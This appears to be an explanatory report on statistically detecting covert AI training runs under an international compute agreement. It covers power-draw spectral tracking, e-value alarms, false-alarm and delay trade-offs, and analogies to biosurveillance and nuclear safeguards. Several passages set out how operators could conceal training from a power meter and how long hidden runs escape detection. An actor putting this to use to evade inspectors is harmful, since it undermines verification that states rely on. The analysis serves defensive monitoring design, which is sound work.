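Even so, an e-detector may be certain to raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Inspectors who want to limit the chance of ever raising one can give the gamblers less money. If the starting sums over all future days add up to no more than one unit, Ville's inequality applies to the combined wealth. Shin and colleagues find that the delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, because gamblers who join later start with less.

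In the running example, suppose the gambler who joins on day $j$ starts with $1/(j(j+1))$ units, so that all the starting amounts add up to one, and the inspectors allow a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. By the first-order calculation, a run that starts a year after monitoring begins takes about 30 days to detect, and one that starts after ten years takes about 39. If 1,000 facilities were monitored this way, at most 50 on average would ever have a false alarm, compared with 100 false alarms a year in the earlier predictive-value example. The extra two or three weeks are hard to justify if an alarm only prompts a second look at the data, but they make more sense if it automatically leads to a formal accusation against another state.

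## Detecting training from a datacentre's power supply

Kimpson and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how long hidden training could go undetected at a whole data centre. They simulate a site's power use, search it for the periodic pattern of a large training run, and use e-values to combine the results until the evidence is strong enough for an alarm.

### The rhythm of training

Large training runs are usually synchronous. Each chip computes its share of a batch, then all the chips exchange results before any of them starts the next batch. A chip uses about 30% less power during the exchange than while computing. The cycle takes about a second, and thousands of chips go through it together, so the whole site's power use rises and falls with them. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) describes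 swings of tens of megawatts, large enough to worry grid operators.

The swings can be measured from outside the data centre. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that a year of high-speed grid measurements by the utility Dominion contained an oscillation of about 0.40 hertz (Hz), or one cycle every two and a half seconds. Data centres' workloads caused it, though engineers first thought it was a stability problem in the grid.

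During inference, requests join and leave the queue at every step, so power use fluctuates at many frequencies at once rather than following a shared beat as in training. In the simulations, inference produces more total fluctuation than training in the relevant frequency range, but training concentrates its fluctuation in a narrow peak, known as a spectral line.

The line's frequency changes during a run because every chip has to wait for the slowest, so one overheating chip or congested cable can slow the whole run by tens of percent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours. Power management can also change the run's speed. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster of 83,000 chips. When a piece of the cluster's power equipment nears its limit, Meta lowers the power limit of every chip it supplies,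 since slowing only a few would hold up the whole job anyway.

### The meter and the tracker

The inspectors own the meter, which could be a tamper-protected sensor clamped around the site's input cable. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator controls everything on the datacentre's side of the meter and knows exactly how the detector works.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, and each reading can average over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the share of five-minute windows in which training is detected falls to 33%. It falls to 32% if each reading averages over a full second, because the high and low parts of a one-second cycle then cancel out. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second. These requirements are modest for a meter, but the monthly readings in the invented warehouse case would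 be useless for this purpose.

The software that searches for the line, called a Viterbi tracker, comes from passive sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, where analysts also look for faint tones that drift in pitch. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the strength of the signal at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz in each. It then calculates $L_{kj}$, the logarithm of the strength at frequency $k$ in frame $j$ divided by that frame's median. Finally, it looks for the path through the frames, with one frequency $k_j$ in each, that has the highest score:

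$$V = \frac{1}{36} \max_{k_1, \dots, k_{36}} \left[ \sum_{j=1}^{36} L_{k_j j} \; - \; \sum_{j=2}^{36} |k_j - k_{j-1}| \right]$$

The first sum is higher when a path stays on strong frequencies. The second subtracts one point for every step to a neighbouring frequency. A real line moves slowly, so a path that follows it loses few points. Random noise also has strong spots, but they are scattered, so a path that jumped between them would lose most of the points it gained.

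The tracker reports training when $V$ exceeds about 0.91, which also happens in 1% of windows without a large training run. At that threshold, the frequencies along the path are typically about two and a half times as strong as the median, after the deductions for movement.

### Results when the operator does not hide

Each simulated site has one main workload that uses 90% of the peak computing power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs (further training of finished models) share the rest. The main workload is training in one set of 200 recordings and inference in another. Because the small jobs appear in both sets, the tracker has to detect the large training run rather than just any training at the site.

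The tracker detected every training window when the frequency typically wandered by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% when it wandered by 1.5 Hz, which is more than the average frequency. A conventional test for a line at a fixed frequency detected 98% of windows when the frequency didn't wander, but only 23% when it typically wandered by 0.4 Hz. The tracker was also compared with a near-optimal test that uses the exact average spectra of both kinds of site, which real inspectors wouldn't have. That test detected every window, so a better tracker could gain at most four percentage points.

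The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it corresponds to only two of the 200 recordings without a large run. The true rate could easily be two or three times as high. The false-alarm rate for the whole-run test is more certain because it is based on 5,000 windows without a large run.

### From five-minute scores to an alarm

Instead of raising an alarm for every high score among a day's 288 windows, Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows in three steps. They first convert each score into a p-value, which measures how unusual it would be at a site without a large training run:

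$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of the 5,000 comparison windows that score at least } V}{5{,}001}$$

They then turn the p-value into an e-value:

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

Without a large run, $p$ is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of $e$ is then

$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}} \, dp = 1$$

as the definition of an e-value requires. Low p-values multiply the gambler's wealth, and high ones reduce it by up to half:

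| Window | p-value | e-value |
|---|---|---|
| Scores below every comparison window | 1 | 0.5 |
| Scores in the top quarter | 0.25 | 1 |
| Scores in the top 1% | 0.01 | 5 |
| Scores above every comparison window | 1/5,001 | 35.4 |

The third step is to multiply the e-values as they arrive and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. By Ville's inequality, the test has at most a 0.1% chance of ever raising an alarm at a site without a large run. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, the test raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15% (95% interval 0.05% to 0.44%), which is consistent with that limit.

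With these numbers, detecting a run that nobody tries to hide would take roughly 10 to 25 minutes. Two windows with the highest possible e-value give a product of 1,250, which is above the alarm threshold of 1,000. If each window only just reaches the top 1%, the product passes the threshold at the fifth window.

### How long concealed runs last

The researchers also tried eight ways of hiding a run from the meter, at 46 settings in total. At 43 of those settings, the tracker still detected at least 95% of windows. Only one method hid more than a quarter of the windows, and they tested two versions of it on 200 simulated day-long runs each.

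| | Version that hides 55% of windows | Version that hides 73% of windows |
|---|---|---|
| Runs flagged within 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| Within 3 hours | 95% | not reported |
| Within 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| Within 24 hours | 100% | 87% |
| Extra compute to train an equally good model | 267% | 93% |

The version that hides more is also cheaper for the operator, so inspectors should plan for the right-hand column. Adjusting the training settings for this version reduces the extra compute slightly, to 81%. With 93% extra compute, the 29-day run on 10,000 H100s would take about 56 days to produce an equally good model. The operator would have to pay for almost four more weeks of computing, which would also give inspectors that much longer to find the run.

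After a day, 13% of runs remain undetected, and these are mostly the hardest cases. Each run keeps its basic rhythm and background all day, and some combinations are much harder to detect than others. If every window had an independent 27% chance of detection, the test would probably flag nearly every run within a few hours. For 25 of the 200 runs, the product of e-values doesn't grow on average, so the test would not flag them however long it ran. The median delay is between one and six hours, but there is no meaningful average delay for all 200 runs, and any summary has to state the undetected share.

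Better software would help only a little. A version of the tracker that adds up the evidence from every possible path, instead of using only the best one, raised detection from 28% to 36% of windows.

### The effect of a long clean period

In all these simulations, the test starts when training starts. A real meter might already have been running for months. The calculation below uses the study's formula to estimate how much difference this would make, but it is not part of the study.

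Clean windows reduce the product. The average of $-\log p$ is 1 when $p$ is uniform, so the logarithm of the product changes on average by

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \log 2 \approx -0.19$$

per clean window. That is about −56 a day, or −1,670 after 30 days. To trigger the alarm, the logarithm has to rise to $\log 1{,}000 = 6.9$, and the most that any window can add is $\log 35.4 = 3.57$. Even if every window during training scored above all 5,000 comparison windows, the alarm would need

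$$\frac{1{,}670 + 6.9}{3.57} \approx 470 \text{ windows} \approx 39 \text{ hours}$$

The delay is longer for a concealed run because each window adds less evidence. The last column below is for a concealed run that a fresh test would detect in exactly an hour, assuming the evidence builds up at a steady rate.

| Clean period before training | Shortest possible delay | Delay for the concealed run |
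|---|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1 day | 1.5 hours | 9 hours |
| 30 days | 39 hours | 10 days |
| 1 year | 20 days | 4 months |

After about a year and a half of clean monitoring, a 29-day run could finish before the alarm went off, even if the operator didn't try to hide it. The problem comes from how the evidence is combined, not from the tracker, and it also makes Wald's test unsuitable for permanent monitoring.

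The simplest remedy is to start a new test every day, so that the 0.1% limit applies to each day separately. An e-detector instead adds a new test with every window, which avoids fixed restarts. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts form over the CUSUM form when nobody can calculate an exact threshold, because it raises the alarm earlier at the same threshold.

However, the threshold has to rise, because at 1,000 an e-detector guarantees an average of only 1,000 windows, or three and a half days, between false alarms. Guaranteeing an average of ten years requires a threshold of about 1.05 million. A run with the highest possible e-values would then trigger the alarm after 20 minutes, and the concealed run in the table after about two hours, however long the site had been clean. In exchange, inspectors give up the 0.1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Restarting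 wouldn't help detect the 25 runs whose evidence never builds up.

### Harmless loads with a similar rhythm

An alarm from this system shows that something at the site is using power in a regular cycle, but the cause may not be training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads, including a repetitive non-AI program, an oscillating power controller and inference requests that arrive in regular bursts. They tried three classifiers, two of which combine the tracker's score with other features of the recording. All three misclassified each load as training at least 97% of the time.

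More sensitive software can't separate two loads that produce the same readings. But some of these loads may be rarer at a large site than the simulations suggest. On a real A100, an older Nvidia chip, the researchers measured a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz caused by the chip's power management. The power controllers on different chips are not synchronised, so their combined power swing should grow with the square root of the number of chips, while the swing from synchronous training grows in proportion to the number. With 10,000 chips, the controllers' cycle would be about 100 times weaker relative to training than on a single chip.

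The 0.1% false-alarm rate doesn't apply to a site with a harmless load of this kind. If ten of 1,000 monitored sites had one, all ten could raise an alarm on the first day, and raising the threshold would only delay the alarms. Inspectors would have to visit each of the ten, identify the cause and add the line to a list of known lines, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their own instruments.

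An agreement that allows training runs below a FLOP threshold is harder to check, because the tracker may also detect permitted runs, and inspectors would need to know how large each run was. Total energy use is a poor guide to a run's size. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate how much computation an operator could disguise within a given power record. Using measurements on A100s, they put the worst-case limit at 116% of what the chips could perform at full speed in the declared number format, which rules out almost nothing. With the strictest additional checks, including rerunning the declared work, the limit falls to 5.9%.

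### How far the simulations can be trusted

None of the power recordings in the main tests come from a real data centre. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) provides the model of training power, which is based on published research because operators have not released measurements from the newest sites. Real cycles recorded by grid operators give this model some support. The inference model has less support, because Kimpson and colleagues built it from descriptions of how serving software works and have not compared it with real measurements. If real inference is more regular than they assume, the false-alarm rate will be higher than 0.1%.

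An experiment on a single chip can't show whether training is detectable from a datacentre's power supply, because a single chip never has to wait for other chips. On one A100, the training rhythm changed power use by only about 0.4%. The researchers plan a test with many chips and an external meter, but do not yet have the equipment.

The results for concealed runs cover only one day. The guarantee also assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent, but at a real site the same background jobs might run for weeks and produce high scores in many windows. All the results apply only to synchronous training with a rhythm in the range the tracker searches, and to the concealment methods the researchers thought of.

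The overhead of concealment is also uncertain. The 93% figure comes from training a language model with 30 million parameters (adjustable weights) on a single chip, repeated three times. Nobody has measured the overhead for models as large as those an agreement would regulate. If it were much lower for them, the time curves might still hold, but operators would have more incentive to hide their training.

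Equipment installed for the grid's benefit may also weaken the signal. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, the American utility Southern Company limits swings in a site's power use to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, which covers the tracker's whole search range. The hypothetical 16 MW warehouse would already comply, since a 30% swing there is under 5 MW. A site of several hundred megawatts might have to smooth its load, which would hide training from a meter at the site boundary as effectively as smoothing done to conceal it. Inspectors would then need a meter closer to the chips.

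*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports real measurements at the chip, taken about 10 million times a second with a probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, the software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models that were new to it. It identifies training largely by the brief drop in power when the chip updates the model's weights. However, the method classifies each recording separately and does not measure how long it would take to detect a training run. Inspectors would also need access to the inside of the building and a probe on every chip they wanted to check.

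Kimpson's monitor of electrical current does have a measured detection delay, but it was also tested on a single H200 chip. It compares the chip's current with recordings made during declared work, so it responds to any other activity. Its alarm was on for 99.8% of the time that the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs. This is useful if an agreement requires operators to declare everything they run, but inspectors can't tell from the alarm whether the undeclared work was training.

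## Choosing between fewer misses, fewer false alarms and earlier alarms

If Kimpson and colleagues lowered their power detector's alarm threshold from 1,000 to 100, it would take 15 minutes instead of 25 to flag an unconcealed training run whose windows each just reach the top 1%. But the limit on the chance of a false alarm would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

The factory example, in which training on a hidden cluster raises the daily meter reading by $d$ standard deviations, puts the whole trade-off in one line. Suppose inspectors average $n$ days of readings and then decide once whether to raise an alarm. If $\alpha$ is the chance of a false alarm and $\beta$ the chance of a miss, the best they can do is

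$$z_\alpha + z_\beta = d\sqrt{n}$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the level that a standard Gaussian reading exceeds with probability $\alpha$, and $z_\beta$ is the same for $\beta$. Rarer errors mean larger values on the left, which the inspectors have to pay for with more days on the right.

With $d = 1$ and 13 days of readings, the right-hand side is 3.6, which is enough for 1% false alarms and 10% misses, or the reverse. Getting both down to 1% takes 22 days. Halving the meter's noise raises $d$ to 2, and seven days of readings then bring both error rates down to 0.4%. Better data can therefore reduce misses, false alarms and delay together, whereas changing the threshold improves one only by worsening another.

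In *Tradeoffs Driving Policy and Research Decisions in Biosurveillance* (2008), Burkom, Loschen and colleagues added simulated outbreaks to three years of real clinic visits to measure how much finer data help detection. For a 75% chance of detection by the third day, an outbreak needed 660 cases if analysts watched only the statewide count, 170 if they watched a large clinic and 23 if they watched a small one. But watching every small clinic separately creates more series, which produce more false alarms unless each has a stricter threshold. Inspectors would face the same problem if they replaced one substation meter with a meter on every building.

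### ROC curves

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible alarm limit. In the factory example with $d = 1$, a limit of 2.33 on a single reading gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days and a true alarm on 9% of training days. Lowering the limit to 1.64 raises these rates to 5% and 26%. The area under the full curve is 0.76, which is the chance that a random training day has a higher reading than a random ordinary day. The area is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

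An ROC curve does not show how long detection takes. Issues in Science and Technology describes a contest in which four research teams ran their software on data containing eight real outbreaks of respiratory illness. With thresholds that gave a false alarm every two to six weeks, each team's best software detected all eight. Two teams typically detected an outbreak on the first day and the other two about three days later, a difference that sensitivity alone would not show.

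The area under the curve also can't be read in the usual way for continuous monitoring. Kleinman and Abrams (2008), in *Assessing the utility of public health surveillance*, call the curve only "ROC-like" because evaluators count sensitivity per outbreak but specificity per day. Suppose a detector ignores the meter and raises alarms at random. If it does so on 1% of days, it will raise at least one alarm during 25% of 29-day runs. At 5% of days, it will do so during 77% of them. Across all alarm rates, the area under its curve is 0.97. Random alarms could be of some use to an inspectorate, since a random visit can find a run in progress, but at 1,000 facilities even alarms on 1% of days would mean an average of ten visits a day.

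### AMOC curves

Tom Fawcett and Foster Provost worked on problems such as telephone fraud, where earlier alarms are worth more. Their activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve, from *Activity Monitoring* (Fawcett and Provost, 1999), plots detection delay against the false-alarm rate. In a later talk, Provost (2001) recommended counting false alarms per unit of time, which avoids having to choose a window.

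*Generalized AMOC Curves For Evaluation and Improvement of Event Surveillance* (Jiang, Cooper and Neill, 2009) explains how to draw an AMOC curve, which plots detection delay against false-alarm rate. The evaluator picks a threshold and counts how often ordinary data exceed it. They then add simulated events to the same data and record the first day on which each event triggers an alarm. The average delay and the false-alarm rate give one point on the curve, and other thresholds give the rest. Two detectors' curves can cross, as in the paper's illustration of one method that is faster than another below six false alarms a year and slower above that.

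For CUSUM in the factory example, the log-over-divergence law gives the AMOC curve directly. The table below also includes Siegmund's approximation, which is closer to the true average.

| False alarms at each facility | Total a year at 1,000 facilities | Delay by the simple law | Delay by Siegmund's approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 1,000 | 11.8 days | 8.5 days |
| One in 10 years | 100 | 16.4 days | 13.0 days |
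| One in 100 years | 10 | 21.0 days | 17.6 days |
| One in 1,000 years | 1 | 25.6 days | 22.2 days |

An inspectorate that watched one factory and accepted one false alarm a year would detect training after about 12 days. If it watched 1,000 factories and still accepted only one false alarm a year in total, each detector would need an average run length of 1,000 years, and detection would take more than twice as long.

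### Putting all three in one number

An AMOC curve has no axis for misses, so the evaluator has to convert them into days. Jiang and colleagues count a missed event as its full duration plus an optional penalty. The choice of penalty can decide which detector looks better. Suppose two invented detectors have the same false-alarm rate, and an evaluator tests each on ten training runs of 30 days:

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B | Better |
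|---|---|---|---|
| Runs detected | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | B |
| Average delay for detected runs | 3 days | 12 days | A |
| Average delay, counting a miss as 30 days | 11.1 days | 13.8 days | A |
| Average delay, counting a miss as 60 days | 20.1 days | 16.8 days | B |
| Sensitivity × share of the run still to come | 0.63 | 0.54 | A |

Detector B scores better than A if a miss is counted as a delay of more than 43.5 days. If inspectors can still seize a finished model, a late alarm is much better than none, which justifies a large penalty for misses. If the operator copies the weights abroad on the last day, an alarm on day 29 is little better than a miss, so the penalty should be smaller.

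The measure in the last row comes from *Assessing surveillance using sensitivity, specificity and timeliness* (2006), where Kleinman and Abrams weight an ordinary ROC curve by the time that detection saves. They also add time as a third dimension, so that the curve becomes a surface. Kleinman and Abrams (2006), in *Evaluating Outbreak-Detection Methods Using Simulations*, summarise three ways to build it:

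- The "tent" starts with an ordinary ROC curve and raises each point to a height that represents the average share of days saved, compared with an existing system or a latest acceptable date.
- The "step ROC" draws a separate curve for detection by day one, by day two and so on, and places them side by side.
- The "two-threshold" method plots the share of outbreaks detected by several dates against both sensitivity and specificity.

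The volume under each surface is at most 1, which a detector reaches if it catches everything at the first possible moment without false alarms. In the simulations, the three volumes were similar, and all were much smaller than the area under the ordinary curve, which does not penalize lateness.

A single volume makes it easy to rank detectors, but most of it comes from false-alarm rates that no inspectorate could tolerate. One false alarm a year across 1,000 facilities is a daily rate of about 0.0003% per facility, which is at the very edge of the surface. Kleinman and Abrams suggest cutting off the unacceptable part of the curve before calculating the area. For compute monitoring, that would remove almost all of the curve, so an AMOC curve with a logarithmic scale for false alarms would probably be more useful.

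They also argue that timeliness is only a proxy for preventing illness, which is what people care about, so they weight each detection by the number of cases it could prevent. They used this measure to compare seven methods on about 20,000 simulated anthrax releases around Boston. An inspectorate could weight detections by the FLOP they prevent. Stopping a 10,000-chip run on day ten would then count a hundred times as much as stopping a 100-chip run on the same day. This weighting would still undervalue alarms near the end of a run if a model is of little use until its training is complete.

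### How outbreak algorithms compare

Real detectors have been far from perfect at all three goals. In *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, Gabriel Bédubourg and Yann Le Strat ran 21 algorithms on 231,000 simulated series of weekly case counts. The series covered 42 combinations of trend, season and noise, and each had 12 years of data. The researchers tested the algorithms on the last 49 weeks, with and without an added outbreak. These are five of the results:

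| Algorithm | False alarms (share of ordinary weeks) | Outbreaks detected | Detected in the first week | Predictive value (per week) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal negative binomial regression | 0.7% | 44.8% | 36.3% | 68.4% |
| Improved Farrington | 1.0% | 43.3% | 34.0% | 58.3% |
| CDC historical limits | 3.6% | 45.0% | 18.7% | 33.2% |
| Bayes 3 | 11.1% | 83.4% | 71.9% | 23.6% |
| CUSUM with regression | 44.2% | 84.4% | 73.8% | 9.9% |

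Bayes 3 detects nearly twice as many outbreaks as the Farrington method but gives 11 times as many false alarms. A poor choice of algorithm can also waste information. The CDC method detects about as many outbreaks as the seasonal regression, but it gives five times as many false alarms and detects only half as many outbreaks in the first week. An agency using the CDC method could switch to the seasonal regression and lose almost nothing.

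CUSUM's poor results are consistent with the theorems about it. The theorems assume a known, stable background, but these series had seasonal patterns and trends. The researchers also used a software package's default settings, and they warn that the results depend on those settings. An inspectorate that installed CUSUM without adapting it to its own meters could get similarly poor results.

Bédubourg and Le Strat also calculated the average time to detection for two of the algorithms and got 1.23 weeks for improved Farrington and 1.16 weeks for a version of CUSUM. The two look almost equally fast, although one detected 43% of outbreaks and the other 81%. The averages presumably leave out the outbreaks each algorithm missed.

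Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on daily data in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*. They simulated 16 kinds of series to represent the more than 12,000 that England's public health agency checked every day, and added outbreaks of four sizes. Among the algorithms with acceptable specificity, the agency's own daily method, RAMMIE, detected the most outbreaks and typically did so two to three days before Farrington Flexible. Farrington Flexible had the highest specificity and raised alarms on a larger share of outbreak days. It was slower partly because the researchers ran it on seven-day totals, which dilute a sudden rise.

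RAMMIE's advantage is smaller than it looks. Its average specificity was 95.3%, against 98.1% for Farrington Flexible, so it raised about two and a half times as many false alarms. A lower threshold would presumably have made Farrington Flexible faster too. The scoring also counted a missed outbreak as detected on its last day. Noufaily and colleagues call this penalty quite high and note that it makes an algorithm that misses many outbreaks look slow as well.

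A fairer comparison holds the false-alarm rate constant. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* (Mathes, Lall and colleagues, 2017) did this for New York City's emergency room data. With specificity fixed at 95%, the best method that looked only at changes over time detected 19% of simulated outbreaks, and the next two detected 16% and 15%. The weakness of the signal mattered much more than the choice among these three methods, so the city would probably gain more from better data than from another algorithm.

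### Choosing an operating point

An operating point is the place on the curve where an agency decides to run its detector. To choose it rationally, inspectors need a price for each kind of error. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $c$ the cost of each day's delay in detecting a violation. With $N$ facilities, $V$ violations a year, an average run length of $\gamma$ days and a divergence of $D$, the yearly cost is approximately

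$$C_F \, \frac{365N}{\gamma} \; + \; c\,V \, \frac{\log \gamma}{D}$$

The first term falls as $\gamma$ rises and the second grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest number of false alarms a year across all facilities:

$$\frac{365N}{\gamma} = \frac{cV}{D\,C_F}$$

In the factory example $D$ is 0.5, so with one violation a year, inspectors should accept $2c/C_F$ false alarms a year. If a day's delay is as bad as one false alarm, the best number is two false alarms a year, and the delay is about 24 days. If a day's delay is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best number is 100 a year, or one per facility every ten years, and the delay is 16.4 days.

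This calculation treats every day of delay as equally costly and assumes that training continues until the alarm. A miss needs its own price, $C_M$, when inspectors have one last chance to act, such as the day before a run ends. They should then investigate if the probability that training is under way exceeds

$$\frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

After the ten readings in the earlier CUSUM table, that probability was 12% if training had a one in 1,000 chance of starting on any given day. An investigation would then be worthwhile if a miss were more than about eight times as harmful as a false alarm. If the daily chance were one in 365,000, a miss would have to be about 2,800 times as harmful. Inspectors who expect violations to be very rare should therefore investigate a weak signal only if they think a violation would be extremely harmful.

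Staffing may determine the choice before anyone estimates these costs. Burkom and colleagues describe health departments where one or two people do all the surveillance. If each investigation takes half a day and several alarms arrive every week, investigators fall behind. Suppose an inspectorate has ten teams and each can check one site a month. It can handle 120 false alarms a year, or one per facility every 8.3 years. At that rate, the detection delay is 16.0 days. Doubling the number of teams would shorten it by only 1.4 days.

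### Cheap alarms and costly checks

In a two-stage system, a quick check, such as a comparison with chip purchase records, removes false alarms before a visit. It can also speed up detection, because it allows inspectors to set a lower threshold for the first alarm.

Suppose each of the 1,000 facilities has a detector that gives one false alarm a year and takes 11.8 days to detect a real violation. The quick check takes three more days and dismisses 99% of false alarms. Ten false alarms a year across all the facilities then go on to the costly stage, and the total delay for a real violation is 14.8 days. Without the quick check, detectors set to give the same ten false alarms a year in total would take 21.0 days.

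More generally, a check that divides the number of false alarms by $k$ saves time if it takes less than

$$\frac{\log k}{D}$$

days. For $k = 100$ in the factory example, that is 9.2 days. A check that took two weeks would be slower than simply raising the threshold, though it might still help if it produced evidence that a statistical alarm can't.

Any second check will wrongly dismiss some real alarms, and it also takes labour. A thousand checks of three days each would keep about 14 analysts busy full-time for a year.

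A simpler check is to wait for a second alarm from the same detector. Jiang and colleagues tested this by adding 240 simulated influenza outbreaks to a year of emergency room records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. For a widely used program that looks for geographical clusters of patients, investigating only after two consecutive daily alarms gave a shorter average delay than investigating after one, at every false-alarm rate they plotted. Waiting can save time because random errors often produce isolated alarms, whereas an outbreak produces several in a row. A detector that ignores isolated alarms can therefore use a lower threshold at the same false-alarm rate. The benefit would probably be smaller for CUSUM, which already adds up evidence from several days.

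### Can states agree on the costs?

Governments would probably never agree on how harmful a missed violation or a false accusation is. A government that fears a rival's secret model would see each day of delay in detection as a serious harm. A country with 400 of the 1,000 facilities would care more about false alarms, since it would face 40% of them. Each side would also have a reason to exaggerate the harm to itself in negotiations.

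Even if the parties refuse to discuss how to weigh delays against false alarms, they do so when they choose a threshold. Suppose they agree on one false alarm per facility every ten years, which amounts to 100 a year across all facilities. Reducing that total by one would add about 0.02 days to the detection delay. If they keep the threshold where it is, and one violation happens a year, they are treating a day's delay as about 50 times as bad as a false alarm. That figure rises to about 500 if violations happen only once a decade.

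This reply shows that a threshold always implies some weighting of errors and delay, but it doesn't show that governments should negotiate over that weighting. Two governments could accept the same threshold while disagreeing about how harmful delay is and how many violations there are, and asking them to settle those disagreements first might prevent a deal.

The logarithm also makes a compromise easier. Suppose one government thinks a day's delay is as bad as 50 false alarms, and another thinks it is as bad as half of one. Under the formula, the first would choose 100 false alarms a year and a delay of 16.4 days, and the second would choose one false alarm a year and a delay of 25.6 days. Their preferred delays differ by only nine days, even though the first government weighs delay a hundred times more heavily. A compromise of ten false alarms a year would mean a delay of 21.0 days, and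 the country with 400 facilities would face about four false alarms.

Negotiators could also set minimum requirements instead of assigning weights to misses, false alarms and delays. Noufaily and colleagues propose asking decision-makers for such requirements, for example a specificity above 98%, and then choosing the algorithm that best meets their other priorities. An AI agreement would need a much stricter limit, because with one test a day at each of 1,000 facilities, a specificity of 98% would allow up to 7,300 false alarms a year.

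## Violation size and the deadline for detection

In the factory example, detection took about 12 to 26 days, depending on how many false alarms inspectors accept. These figures are for a hidden cluster just large enough to raise the daily reading by one standard deviation. A smaller cluster is harder to detect, but training a model on it also takes longer, so inspectors have more time. Reporting a single delay for violations of all sizes hides both effects.

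### Significant quantities and conversion times

Nuclear inspectors set goals for size and time together. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in processing. For plutonium it is 8 kg, and for highly enriched uranium it is enough to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. The conversion time is how long the country would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA bases its timeliness goals, the periods within which inspectors should detect a diversion, on these conversion times:

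| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure unirradiated compounds, such as plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For metal, the goal is three or four times the conversion time, so inspectors could meet it and still be too late.

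An AI agreement could use a FLOP limit as the significant quantity and the length of the training run as the conversion time. For 10,000 H100s and a limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP, the conversion time would be 29 days. The analogy fails in one important respect, because an operator with half the chips can train the same model in twice the time, while a country with half the plutonium it needs can't make a bomb by waiting.

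The closest nuclear equivalent is protracted diversion, in which a plant's operator removes a significant quantity gradually instead of all at once (abrupt diversion). Suppose the errors in a plant's monthly accounts are independent, with a standard error of 2 kg. (Real errors are linked, because one month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock.) An abrupt diversion of 8 kg of plutonium is then four standard errors. An alarm limit of 2.4 standard errors, which gives one false alarm in ten years, would detect it in the same month with 95% probability. If the same 8 kg is spread over a year, it is a third of a standard error each month, and a limit on single months would probably miss it.

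Statisticians working on nuclear safeguards in the 1980s therefore studied sequential tests, including Page's CUSUM, which add up small losses over many months. Even a CUSUM designed for exactly this rate of loss, with one false alarm in ten years, would take about 25 months on average to raise an alarm, by Siegmund's approximation. The operator would have had enough plutonium more than a year earlier.

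### How delay and deadline change with size

The same comparison is possible for covert training, but no published work appears to make it. The result below is therefore a calculation from invented meter readings, not an established finding.

Suppose that 10,000 H100s raise a site's daily reading by one standard deviation, that the increase is proportional to the number of chips, and that inspectors accept one false alarm per site every ten years. By the log-over-divergence law, the delay is inversely proportional to the square of the shift. With $N$ chips,

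$$\text{days to detect} = 16.4 \left(\frac{10{,}000}{N}\right)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{days to finish} = 29 \left(\frac{10{,}000}{N}\right)$$

where finishing means reaching $10^{25}$ FLOP. Halving the number of chips doubles the time the operator needs but quadruples the time the inspectors need.

| H100s | Days to detect | Days to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 262 | 116 |
| 5,000 | 66 | 58 |
| 10,000 | 16.4 | 29 |
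| 20,000 | 4.1 | 14.5 |
| 40,000 | 1.0 | 7.2 |

The average time to detection equals the length of the training run at about 5,700 chips, where both are 51 days. On average, inspectors would detect a larger run before it finished and a smaller one only afterwards.

The general formula shows what this critical size depends on. If each chip performs $r$ FLOP a day and raises the reading by $\delta$ standard deviations, the limit is $H$ FLOP and the average run length is $\gamma$ days, then

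$$N^* = \frac{2\,r \log \gamma}{\delta^2 H}$$

A meter with half the noise doubles $\delta$ and cuts the critical size to a quarter, about 1,400 chips. With the original meter, making false alarms ten times rarer raises the critical size to about 7,300 chips. A lower FLOP limit also raises the critical size, because the operator reaches the limit sooner while the meter reading stays the same. With a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, only runs on more than about 57,000 chips would be caught in time.

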